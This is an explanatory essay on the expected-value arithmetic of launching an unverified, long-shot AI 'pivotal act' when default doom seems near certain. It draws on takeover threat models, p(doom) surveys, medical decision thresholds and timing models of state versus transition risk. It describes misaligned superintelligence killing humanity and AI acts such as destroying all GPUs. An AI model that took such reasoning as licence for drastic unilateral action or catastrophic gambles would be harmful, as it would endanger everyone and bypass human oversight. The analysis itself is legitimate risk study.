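# Launching a Long-Shot AI or Waiting When Doom Seems Nearly Certain: The Expected-Value Arithmetic

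## What is the argument for launching a long shot?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Misalignment is most worrying in a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct or stop it once it was running. Some researchers believe that, unless something changes, this will almost certainly end in doom, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

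Anyone who believes doom is nearly certain has to take seriously a plan that would otherwise be mad. Suppose a developer has a powerful AI that might be able to end the danger, but nobody has verified that it is safe, and it will probably fail, perhaps by killing everyone. Normally those risks would be reason enough not to deploy it. But if humanity has a 1% chance of surviving without the plan and a 3% chance with it, the plan triples the chance of survival, and refusing it on grounds of safety begins to look like a mistake in arithmetic. Deploying an unverified AI in the hope that it ends the danger is a launch, and a launch is a long shot when its chance of success is low but supposedly still better than humanity's chance without it.

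### Why some people expect doom by default

The 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes its case in ten points. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the all-round reasoning ability that lets people do science. The essay's core argument is that such an AI would probably overtake human scientists quickly, because engineers can optimize a machine for science, whereas evolution never selected human brains for it. Go-playing programs took about a year to progress from losing every match against the weakest professionals to beating the best players in the world.

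According to the essay, most plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a human brain on a computer at high speed, would kill everyone if carried out. Even without any hatred of people, a plan for almost any hard goal is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. People are a resource because their bodies and food are usable matter, and a threat because they might build a rival AI. Current training methods supposedly produce systems that are more like a random draw from these plans than like a team of well-meaning human scientists. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but they cannot yet read a system's goals from its internal numbers or write the goals in directly.

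They also get only one attempt. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, discusses this in a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

The dispute over whether doom is nearly certain or only a serious concern is largely about which outcome needs more things to go right. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, dismisses one widely read catastrophe scenario as mostly science fiction because each added detail makes a story less probable. People who expect doom answer that their conclusion does not depend on the details, because many paths lead to the same end, while survival needs a long chain of successes.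 Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares compares the situation to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison holds if humanity is that badly outmatched and has no way to stop playing. Optimists deny both. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), they point out that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, and that people have usually fixed dangerous problems as they emerged.

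### Why one developer might act alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, argued in 2022 that a developer cannot avert the danger of superintelligence just by declining to build it, because other developers could still do so. He guessed that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more would have it. Even if the big developers jointly held back, he argued, they would only delay the problem unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, harmless AI would not help either, because everyone else could still build a strong, harmful one.

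This leads to the idea of a pivotal act, a single action, usually imagined as done with AI, that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train large AI systems. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and does not advocate it. Researchers also use the term more loosely for any action that drastically improves humanity's prospects, such as running copies of fifty human researchers at ten thousand times normal speed so that they have centuries to work on alignment.

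Real companies already reason somewhat like this, if Jacob Coxon is right. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, described the company as locked in a race: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). This is one departing employee's account, and racing to build AI first is not yet launching one to stop everybody else. But both justify an otherwise unacceptable risk by comparing it with what others will do.

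### The premises

Two symbols make the argument easier to state. Let *s* be default survival, the probability that humanity survives if nobody carries out the plan. Let *q* be the success probability, the probability that the launch works and humanity survives because of it. The argument is then:

1. Default survival is near zero.
2. The launch has a somewhat higher chance: *q* is greater than *s*.
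3. A failed launch is no worse than what would have happened anyway.
4. One should take the option that gives humanity the better chance of survival.
5. Therefore, one should launch.

Waiting here means never launching. A developer who may still launch next year has a different and more complicated choice.

If survival is all that matters, the argument needs only the claim that *q* is greater than *s* and the rule of taking the better chance. By definition, *q* counts only the cases in which the launch works, so launching gives humanity the better chance even if every failed launch is fatal. The argument does not strictly need default survival to be near zero, but that premise makes it more persuasive, because when *s* is 1%, it is easy to believe that some plan has a better chance.

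The premise about failure is ambiguous. It may mean that a failed launch is harmless and leaves the default chance of survival unchanged, in which case any success probability above zero justifies launching. Or it may mean that a failed launch kills everyone, but that everyone was going to die anyway, in which case the launch breaks even only when *q* equals *s*. The two readings are easy to confuse when *s* is tiny, because a fatal failure then destroys so little chance of survival that it seems harmless. An unverified AI powerful enough to stop every other developer would not obviously fail harmlessly.

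Each premise is open to question. The near-zero chance of survival by default is an estimate, so it matters how small an error would reverse the conclusion. It also matters whether *s* is a fixed number and whether launching and waiting are the only options, since MIRI itself now calls for an international halt. The claim that launching gives a higher chance of survival leaves open how much higher that chance must be. Whether a failed launch is no worse than the default depends partly on timing. A launch that fails this year may deprive people now alive of the years they would have had before doom arrived, and it removes any opportunity to launch later with better odds. Choosing the option with the better chance of survival assumes that doing so maximizes expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It also assumes that plain probability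 is the right measure of progress, but some people prefer log odds, a scale on which a step from 1% to 2% counts for far more than one from 50% to 51%.

Another difficulty with holding that *s* is near zero and *q* is higher is that the same considerations lower both. People who put default survival near zero do so largely because nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, and the AI in a launch is itself a powerful AI that nobody knows to be aligned. Yudkowsky insists that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because any AI able to stop all the other developers is also able to kill everyone. A defender of the launch therefore needs to give some reason for thinking that *q* falls less than *s*.

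### How low Yudkowsky sets the bar

Yudkowsky also gives the clearest statement of how far despair about the default outcome can lower one's standards. In the same 2022 essay, he explained that in calling alignment lethally difficult he was not demanding a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he wrote. He would accept a powerful AI that would carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared how it worked or how its builders had arrived at it.

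An AI that met Yudkowsky's bar would be much better than a long shot, even though a coin flip on a billion deaths is appalling by any ordinary standard. If there is a less than 50% chance that more than a billion people die, there is a more than 50% chance that at most a billion do. Humanity survives in all of those cases, so *q* would be more than one half. Yudkowsky also asks for a justified belief that the AI will not kill literally everyone, which the developer of an unverified system lacks.

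Yudkowsky remarks in passing that anyone who managed to build an AI that wasn't almost certain to kill everyone could probably get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. If that is right, plans with a 3% or a 10% chance of success should be rare, because most plans will be close to hopeless and the rest will be close to good. A developer who believes they have a 3% plan has then probably either misjudged a hopeless one or stopped work a little too early. Yudkowsky does not derive this claim, and the difficulty may not be distributed so conveniently.

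He offers the bar he would accept as a definition of success for alignment research, not as a recommendation to launch, and he adds that the field is not on course to reach it. He does not advise anyone in the passage to deploy a system that falls short of the bar just because the default is worse.

### How likely is doom, and on what condition?

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to give the sort of figures that the argument needs, but both attach conditions. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95%, and *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quotes Soares at "at least 95%". Soares's estimate assumes that current trends continue. Yudkowsky, writing in *Time* in 2023, described the most likely result of building superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has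 its condition in the title, and its near certainty applies to a superintelligence built with today's methods.

The chance of survival by default, *s*, includes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, because governments forbid it or it proves harder than expected, and futures in which somebody finds better methods first. It can therefore be much higher than the chance of surviving superintelligence built with today's methods. As an invented example, suppose the chance of doom is 95% if developers build it with today's methods, the chance that they do so is 60%, and all other futures are safe. The chance of doom is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, and *s* is 43%. On the same assumptions, *s* can be as low as 5% only if both probabilities are at least 95%, which means being almost sure both that superintelligence built this way would kill everyone and that nothing will prevent people from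 building it this way.

Soares does not sound sure of the second point. In October 2026 he agreed with an interviewer that there was a more than 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, but he also said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable", as Gioino reports. Because the 50% figure covers only ten years, his answer is compatible with a very low *s* but does not commit him to one.

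Other estimates of the chance of doom span nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Scribner (2026) collects several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, and Scribner reports no condition for that figure. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

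People who work or have worked at AI companies mostly give figures closer to Hinton's than to Yampolskiy's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that all humans die within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but that category is broader than extinction. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former AI lab employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda, who put it at no less than 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports both figures and Palisade's admission that its sample is not representative.

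In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He does not expect them to go quite that fast and hopes the true probability is much lower, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. By takeover he means that AI systems are in charge on Earth as humans are today. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some might well survive, so the coin flip is not an estimate of extinction. A takeover may still count as doom if the loss of control is permanent.

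Surveys give even lower figures. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, collecting the answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Only one in ten of the researchers invited responded, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at those venues. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. It also describes a panel of 272 experts who rated most of 24 AI risks as more than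 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so its figures are of little use for estimating *s*.

The choice of estimate can matter more than anything about the plan itself. Suppose a launch has a *q* of 3% and kills everyone if it fails. If Yampolskiy's figure describes the default, *s* is 0.01%, and the launch multiplies humanity's chance of survival by 300. If the median answer in the AI Impacts survey describes it, *s* is about 90%, and the same launch cuts the chance of survival to 3%.

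## How much better than waiting must the long shot be?

Those last calculations use the simplest form of the choice. The developer must launch now or never, and every failed launch ends in doom. Only survival counts, so every future in which humanity survives has the same value, *V*, and doom has a value of zero. The expected value of launching is *q* × *V*, and the expected value of waiting is *s* × *V*, so launching is better whenever *q* is greater than *s*.

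In principle, then, the long shot needs to be only slightly better than waiting. A 1.01% chance beats a 1% chance, although nobody could estimate either number that precisely. A more valuable future (a larger *V*) raises the stakes but favours neither option, because humanity could flourish for millions of years whether it survived with the plan or without it.

### A thousand worlds

People understand a risk better as "15 out of 100" than as "15%", according to a systematic review summarised in *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format*, the protocol for a trial on presenting medical evidence. In those terms, if *s* is 1% and *q* is 3%, 10 out of 1,000 equally likely worlds survive if the developer waits, and 30 survive if the developer launches. Launching is better, but 970 worlds still end in doom, so a developer who follows the rule correctly should expect the plan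 to fail.

The 30 worlds that survive a launch may include all 10 that would have survived anyway, because both outcomes depend on alignment turning out to be easier than it looks. The launch then saves 20 worlds and destroys none that would have lived. If there is no overlap, it saves 30 worlds and destroys 10. The net gain is 20 in both cases, and at least 960 worlds end in doom whatever the developer does. The two cases are equally good under the rule, because it depends only on how many worlds survive, not on which ones would have survived without the launch.

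### When a failed launch may be harmless

Some failures might not be fatal. The AI could turn out to be too weak for the job, leaving everyone else to carry on as before. Let *d* be the probability that the launch itself causes doom. The launch works with probability *q*, and with the remaining probability, 1 − *q* − *d*, it achieves nothing and humanity is back to its default chance, *s*. So:

survival after launching = *q* + (1 − *q* − *d*)*s*

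Launching is better when this is greater than *s*. Multiplying out the bracket and subtracting *s* from both sides leaves *q* − *qs* − *ds* > 0, which rearranges to:

*q* / (*q* + *d*) > *s*

The left-hand side is the probability that the launch saves humanity, given that it has any effect. If every failure is fatal, *q* + *d* is 1 and the condition reduces to the simple rule. If no failure is fatal, the left-hand side is 1, and any chance of success justifies launching unless survival is already certain. A developer doesn't need to know how often the launch will fizzle, provided that a fizzle really leaves humanity's chance of survival unchanged.

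Suppose *s* is 2%, *q* is 3% and *d* is 17%. In 1,000 worlds, the launch saves 30, kills 170 and leaves 800 as they were. Of those 800, 16 (2%) survive by default. Launching therefore leaves 46 surviving worlds (4.6%), compared with 20 (2%) if the developer waits. The formula gives the same result, since 3/20 is 15%, far above 2%.

This launch is almost six times as likely to kill everyone as to save them, yet it is still much better than waiting. Killing everyone only makes a difference in the few worlds that would otherwise have survived. If the launch's result doesn't depend on which worlds those are, the 170 fatal launches destroy on average only 3.4 worlds that would have survived, while the 30 successes save on average 29.4 that would have died.

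If failure is usually harmless, launching can be justified even when its chance of success is lower than the chance of surviving by waiting. If *s* is 5%, *q* is 1% and *d* is 10%, the chance of survival is 5.45% after launching, compared with 5% after waiting. Launching adds a 1% chance of success and, in most cases, preserves the original chance of survival if it fails.

*AGI Ruin*, the 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky set out his bar for success, gives reasons to doubt that many failures would be harmless. He compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it. If he is right, most failures would presumably count towards *d*. He also remarks that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at destroying the GPUs, "because people will notice". Other developers might respond to a botched attempt by hiding their work or hurrying it,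 which could lower default survival. In the example with a 1% plan, if default survival falls from 5% to 4% after a botched launch, total survival is 4.56% and the developer should have waited. A botched launch could also frighten governments into restricting AI, which would raise default survival.

### The same rule in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic rule, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for cases where no further test is available. Under this rule, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

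For a launch, the disease is doom by default, which has probability 1 − *s*. The treatment is the launch, which saves a doomed world with probability *q* and destroys a safe one with probability *d*. Substituting *q* for *B* and *d* for *H* gives a threshold of *d*/(*q* + *d*), which is 85% when *q* is 3% and *d* is 17%. The probability of doom by default in that example is 98%, which is above the threshold, so the developer should launch. This is the harmless-failure rule written in terms of the probability of doom instead of survival.

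The medical rule holds only if the benefit and harm of treatment don't change with the probability of disease. A launch may not meet that condition, because the usual reasons for expecting doom also lower *q*, which raises the threshold along with the estimate of doom.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh harm from treatment differently from harm from disease. A developer could do the same. Someone who thinks destroying a world that would have lived is nine times as bad as letting a doomed world die should reject the 3% launch above, because 9 × 3.4 is more than 29.4. More worlds would survive if they launched, but they would no longer be judging the choice only by how many survive.

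### Difference, ratio and odds

Raising a 50% chance of survival by a tenth, to 55%, saves 50 worlds in 1,000. Tripling a 1% chance sounds far more impressive but saves only 20, because it adds 2 percentage points rather than 5.

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 3% also looks larger than raising it from 50% to 55% when measured in odds, the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom. The first change moves the odds from 1:99 to 3:97, multiplying them by about 3.06. The second multiplies them by only about 1.22.

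A ratio also depends on whether one counts survival or doom. The launch that triples the chance of survival, from 1% to 3%, reduces the chance of doom from 99% to 97%, a relative reduction of about 2%. A supporter can therefore call the plan three times better than waiting, while an opponent can say just as truthfully that it removes one fiftieth of the risk. Odds avoid this problem because the odds of survival rise by the same factor as the odds of doom fall.

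If *q* is greater than *s*, launching beats waiting whether we compare the two probabilities by difference, ratio or odds. The size of the improvement depends on the measure, which matters once the launch has other downsides, such as breaking the law or destroying trust between governments. Launching raises expected value by (*q* − *s*) × *V*, so a developer should weigh the difference, not the ratio, against those downsides.

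Medical researchers have found that the choice of measure affects people's decisions. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* notes that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the relative risk of death than one described as lowering the risk from 2% to 1%, though both can describe the same effect. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a 25% lower risk of dying from the disease can mean one fewer death per 1,000 women. Relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones particularly when the original risk is small, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids.

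These findings concern small risks of something bad, whereas the launch argument concerns a small chance of something good. People probably make the same mistake in both cases, but that is an inference. A sensible precaution is to state both probabilities, because "from 1% to 3%" is harder to misread than "three times as likely". Reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that people judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentages affected with and without it than from the relative reduction.

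"Modestly higher" is an ambiguous description of a long shot's chances. If default survival is 1% and the launch's chance is a tenth higher, *q* is 1.1% and the launch saves one extra world in 1,000. If its chance is two percentage points higher, *q* is 3% and it saves 20. Both increases could be called modest, but the second triples the chance of survival. Someone can therefore accept the plan's chances because two points seems a small claim, and then be impressed by the plan because of the tripling.

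### One plan against five defaults

In every row of the table, the plan has a 5% chance of success, and only the default varies. The figures for survivors and gain are calculated assuming that every failed launch is fatal. The last column instead gives the highest value of *d* at which the plan still breaks even if all other failures are harmless.

| Default survival | Survivors per 1,000 worlds if waiting | Survivors per 1,000 worlds if launching | Difference in percentage points | Ratio | Highest tolerable *d* |
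|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | +4.9 | 50 | No limit |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | +4 | 5 | No limit |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | −15 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | −45 | 0.1 | 5% |

The developer's competence and the AI's chance of working are the same in every row, but the default chance of survival differs. When the default is 0.1%, launching is worthwhile because refusing would give up almost all of humanity's remaining chance of survival. When the default is 50%, the same launch is reckless because it eliminates nine tenths of the chance humanity would have had by waiting.

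The possible gain is also much smaller than the possible loss. A 5% plan can add at most 5 percentage points, however hopeless the default, but it can subtract 15 or 45 when the default is better. Of the estimates Scribner collected, Yampolskiy's would put the default above the table's top row. The figures from Musk, Hinton and Amodei, if they describe the default, would put it well below the bottom row, where a 5% plan with fatal failures destroys at least 700 worlds in 1,000.

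The top rows resemble being far behind in a card game. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish borrows a strategy from Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player should stop trying to limit the damage and plan around an "out", an unlikely draw that could still win the game. He adds that this doesn't justify bad plans, and that people must find a real out before they can play to it.

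One reader replied that an out may simply be the next few turns going less badly than expected, in which case most gambles on a particular draw are worse than ordinary good play. The default chance of survival, *s*, includes outs of this kind, such as governments acting in time. A developer whose launch fails fatally gives up *s*, just as a player who gambles everything on one card gives up the chance that the opponent stumbles.

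### What counts as success

A plan can do exactly what its developer intended without saving humanity. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of destroying the world's GPUs and otherwise kills everyone, while the default chance of survival is 1%. Destroying the GPUs only buys time, because people can make more, and humanity still has to survive whatever comes afterwards. So *q* is less than 30%, and launching is less than thirty times better than waiting.

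Let *b* be the probability that the plan achieves the delay and *a* the probability that humanity survives after the delay. The plan's probability of success is *q* = *b* × *a*. If *b* is 30% and humanity's chance of survival after the delay is still 1%, *q* is 0.3%, which is worse than the 1% chance from waiting. To break even, the delay must raise the chance of survival to about 3.3%. If the delay raises it to 10%, *q* is 3%, so the plan saves 30 worlds in 1,000 rather than the 300 it seemed to save.

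Harmless failures lower this requirement but don't remove it. With *b* × *a* as the term for successful delays, the harmless-failure formula gives the condition *b*(*a* − *s*) > *ds*. If the delay doesn't improve humanity's chances, *a* equals *s* and the left-hand side is zero. The plan then has no benefit that could justify any risk of a fatal launch.

How much a delay helps depends on what people can do with it, such as making progress on alignment or agreeing to an international halt. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but a delay wouldn't provide the retries. He thinks getting a dangerous AI right on the first critical attempt would be a grave challenge even with unlimited time. On his view, even a very long delay would leave *a* well short of certainty, and a six-month delay might barely change it.

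Default survival, *s*, must be measured to the same endpoint as *q*. A developer cannot compare the chance of surviving the next ten years without a launch with the chance of surviving permanently after one. Both numbers also need the same definition of doom. If a developer sets *s* at 1% because people will probably lose control, but counts a launch as successful if anyone is left alive, the change in definition makes the launch look better.

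## Is it better to launch now or to wait for better odds?

A developer who decides not to launch today can usually spend another year on safety and launch then. Even someone certain that doom will come eventually has to ask whether it will come before a better launch is ready.

Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of success now and would have an 8% chance next year, with a 30% chance of doom before then, and that doom is certain if nobody ever launches. Of 1,000 worlds, 50 survive if the developer launches now. If the developer waits, 300 worlds end before the launch, and 8% of the remaining 700 survive, which makes 56. Waiting is therefore slightly better (5.6% against 5%), even though never launching means certain doom.

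The break-even chance of doom during the year is 37.5%, because a 62.5% chance of lasting the year multiplied by next year's 8% equals today's 5%. Waiting is better when the chance of lasting the year is greater than today's *q* divided by next year's. Only that ratio matters, so a launch whose chances would rise from 50% to 80% has the same break-even point. At that level of risk, the long shot has to improve by only 3 percentage points for waiting to break even, while the better launch has to improve by 30.

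### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in 2014, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to the timing of the first superintelligence. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity stays exposed as it is now. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is the one-off danger of an event such as a launch. A successful launch ends the state risk, but humanity takes the whole transition risk at once. Waiting adds state risk but gives people time to make the transition safer.

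The 2022 paper offers a guess that a superintelligence built that year would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. It estimates that state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. The paper puts the combined risk from new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, higher, at about 8% this century, but even that averages less than 0.1% a year.

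These estimates assume that humanity as a whole chooses when anyone builds a superintelligence. The developer in the launch argument lacks that control, because another developer may build one first. Someone who expects a rival's AI to kill everyone within a few years would put the risk of waiting at tens of percent a year, several hundred times the risk from new technologies in the 2022 paper. The case for launching early depends almost entirely on this difference in risk.

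### Binder's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder with a minimal model from 2021 that compares state risk, the danger of waiting, with transition risk, the danger of launching. The only aim is to maximize the probability that humanity survives. A launch at time *t* works with probability *q*(*t*) and otherwise kills everyone. Until launch, doom strikes at a hazard rate of *h* per year, so the expected time to doom without a launch is 1/*h*. If *h* is 50% a year, that is two years, and the chance of doom in the first year is 39% rather than 50%, because the rate applies only to worlds that have survived so far.

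With a constant hazard rate, the chance of lasting until time *t* is *e*^(−*ht*), so:

survival = *q*(*t*) × *e*^(−*ht*)

Waiting a little longer raises *q* but loses a fraction of the worlds in which anybody could use the improvement. If *q*′ is the amount by which *q* rises per year, waiting increases survival as long as:

*q*′ / *q* > *h*

The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of *q* has fallen to *h*. Doom is certain in this model without a launch, because nobody survives a constant hazard rate indefinitely, but waiting for decades before launching can still be the best choice.

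To find out how long, we need to know how quickly launches become safer. Suppose the transition risk, 1 − *q*, shrinks at a constant rate *g*. Then *q* rises by *g*(1 − *q*) per year, and its proportional growth is *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Setting this equal to *h* and solving for the transition risk gives:

highest acceptable transition risk = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

The developer should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls below. If *g* is 10% and *h* is 0.1% a year, the acceptable risk is about 1%. If *g* stays the same but *h* is 50% a year, the acceptable risk is about 83%. People who think doom is close are therefore right to accept risks that would be far too high in a safer world.

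The table applies the model to a launch that would have a 5% chance of success today, with *g* at 10% a year.

| Expected time to doom | Hazard rate per year | Highest acceptable transition risk | Best wait | Survival after the best wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 46 years | 95% |
| 100 years | 1% | 9% | 23 years | 72% |
| 10 years | 10% | 50% | 6.4 years | 26% |
| 2 years | 50% | 83% | 1.3 years | 8.7% |
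| 1 year | 100% | 91% | 5 months | 5.9% |
| 6 months | 200% | 95.2% | None | 5% |

When the expected time to doom is two years, 481 of 1,000 worlds end before the best launch date. Launching on that date saves 87 of the remaining 519, compared with 50 of the original 1,000 if the developer had launched at once. The last row shows the only case urgent enough that the developer should launch today.

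In the model, one country's interests could also diverge from humanity's. Suppose the danger to humanity is 0.1% a year, but a government that cares only about its own country's survival puts the danger to that country at 1% a year. With *g* at 10%, that government should accept a transition risk of up to 9%, even though the right limit for humanity is 1%.

### Why poor odds are a reason to wait

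Low odds may be acceptable when the alternative is worse, which was the first argument for a long shot, but they are also easy to improve in proportion to their size. With *q* at 5% and *g* at 10%, *q* grows by 9.5 percentage points a year, or 190% of its present value, so waiting is better unless the expected time to doom is under about six months. With *g* at 1%, *q* grows by 19% of its present value a year, and the threshold is about five years.

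If a launch already has a 50% chance of success and *g* is 1%, waiting a year raises that chance by only 1% in relative terms, to 50.5%. The developer should therefore launch now if the expected time to doom is less than 100 years. Launching now is much easier to justify with a 50% chance than with a long shot, even when both are far better than never launching.

Waiting is better if *q* rises by more than *h* × *q* per year, whatever path safety progress takes. If the expected time to doom is five years (*h* = 20%), a 5% plan must gain just over 1 percentage point a year to justify waiting, and a 1% plan just over 0.2 points. Someone who wants to launch the 5% plan today must believe that another year's work would add less than about one point. That belief is separate from the claim that default survival is near zero, and it needs its own evidence.

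If Yudkowsky is right that slightly more effort would make such a plan fairly safe, *q* would rise very steeply from 5%. Launching at 5% would then be a terrible mistake unless doom was only weeks or months away.

### Does safety work help a long shot that much?

Binder's model may overstate how quickly the odds improve for a developer who starts with a 5% chance of success. If a 95% transition risk falls at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of success rises to 14% in the first year, nearly tripling when researchers have removed only about a tenth of the risk. Someone who thinks survival requires a long chain of successes would expect a much smaller gain, because fixing a tenth of the fatal problems does little good if the others still kill everyone.

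Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety progress in a way that fits this worry better. Instead of shrinking the overall probability of failure, safety research shrinks every remaining hazard by the same fraction. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole dangerous period still ahead. The chance of getting through is then:

*q* = *e*^(−*A*)

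A 5% chance of success corresponds to a cumulative hazard *A* of about 3. If safety research reduces the remaining hazard at a proportional rate of *m* per year, *q* grows at a proportional rate of *mA*, so waiting is worthwhile as long as *mA* exceeds the hazard rate during the delay. Gan says this is the same trade-off between safety and exposure that Binder described. The two models differ only in how safety work improves the chance of success.

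The difference is large for long shots. If *m* is 10%, a year's work raises *q* from 5% to 6.6%, compared with an increase to 14% in Binder's model. At the start, *q* grows by 30% a year instead of 190%, so launching now is better if the expected time to doom is less than about three years and four months. If *m* is 1%, that threshold rises to about 33 years.

Suppose a pessimist expects doom in about ten years and thinks safety research makes 1% progress a year. Under Binder's assumption, a launch with a 5% chance of success should wait, because that chance grows 19% a year, which exceeds the 10% hazard rate. Under Gan's, the chance grows only 3% a year, so the launch should go ahead at once. The two models use the same *q*, danger of waiting and nominal rate of progress, but lead to opposite conclusions. To choose between them, a developer would have to know whether the remaining danger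 is mostly one big problem that research might solve or many separate problems, each of which could be fatal.

### How much a month of research might be worth

Gan's own scenario starts with better odds than a long shot. Its figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. In the group's worked example, companies take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Going at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and limiting the risk that each company may run lowers that to about 40%.

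Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an equivalent figure, in which a year of research reduces later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. If research helped a launch with a 5% chance of success at that rate, a year of it would raise the chance to about 34% under Gan's formula.

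However, Gan derived that figure from a guess about how much a pause would help, so it is not evidence that safety research is that productive. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

The scenario shows how a pause can go from useful to harmful. In Gan's model, the danger of waiting comes from the developer's own AI, which keeps running during the pause. Early on, that AI is weak and most of the danger lies ahead, so new safety knowledge is valuable. Near the end, the AI is already dangerous and safety research has little later danger left to reduce. At the usual level of safety research, starting a pause helps until nearly month 16 of 18. That limit moves to nearly month 17 if the developer shifts its capability research computers to safety work during the pause, and to nearly month 15 if it devotes all its computing to customers.

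The model also assumes that a developer cannot avoid waiting by putting more computing into safety research. Devoting all the company's computing to it, instead of the usual 5%, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because extra computing brings diminishing returns and some progress comes from studying AI that is already running.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. Gan finds that a pause does the most good at the start if research is equally productive throughout and old knowledge stays useful, because the lessons can protect every later system. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan shows that this can be right, for example if research becomes three times as productive by the end but half of the early knowledge stops being useful. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then just after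 month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Bostrom, whose 2026 models count the years of life of people now alive, expects unusually fast safety progress just after an AI is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system. If so, a developer who launches on the first possible day would miss the most productive period for making the launch safer.

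### When waiting doesn't improve the odds

Waiting makes a launch safer only if safety work advances in the meantime. If that work has stalled, *q* stays the same and each month of waiting adds state risk. A developer with a best available chance of 5% and no prospect of improving it should launch immediately if never launching is hopeless. The same applies if the developer stops capability research but assigns nobody to safety, unless people elsewhere are making useful progress.

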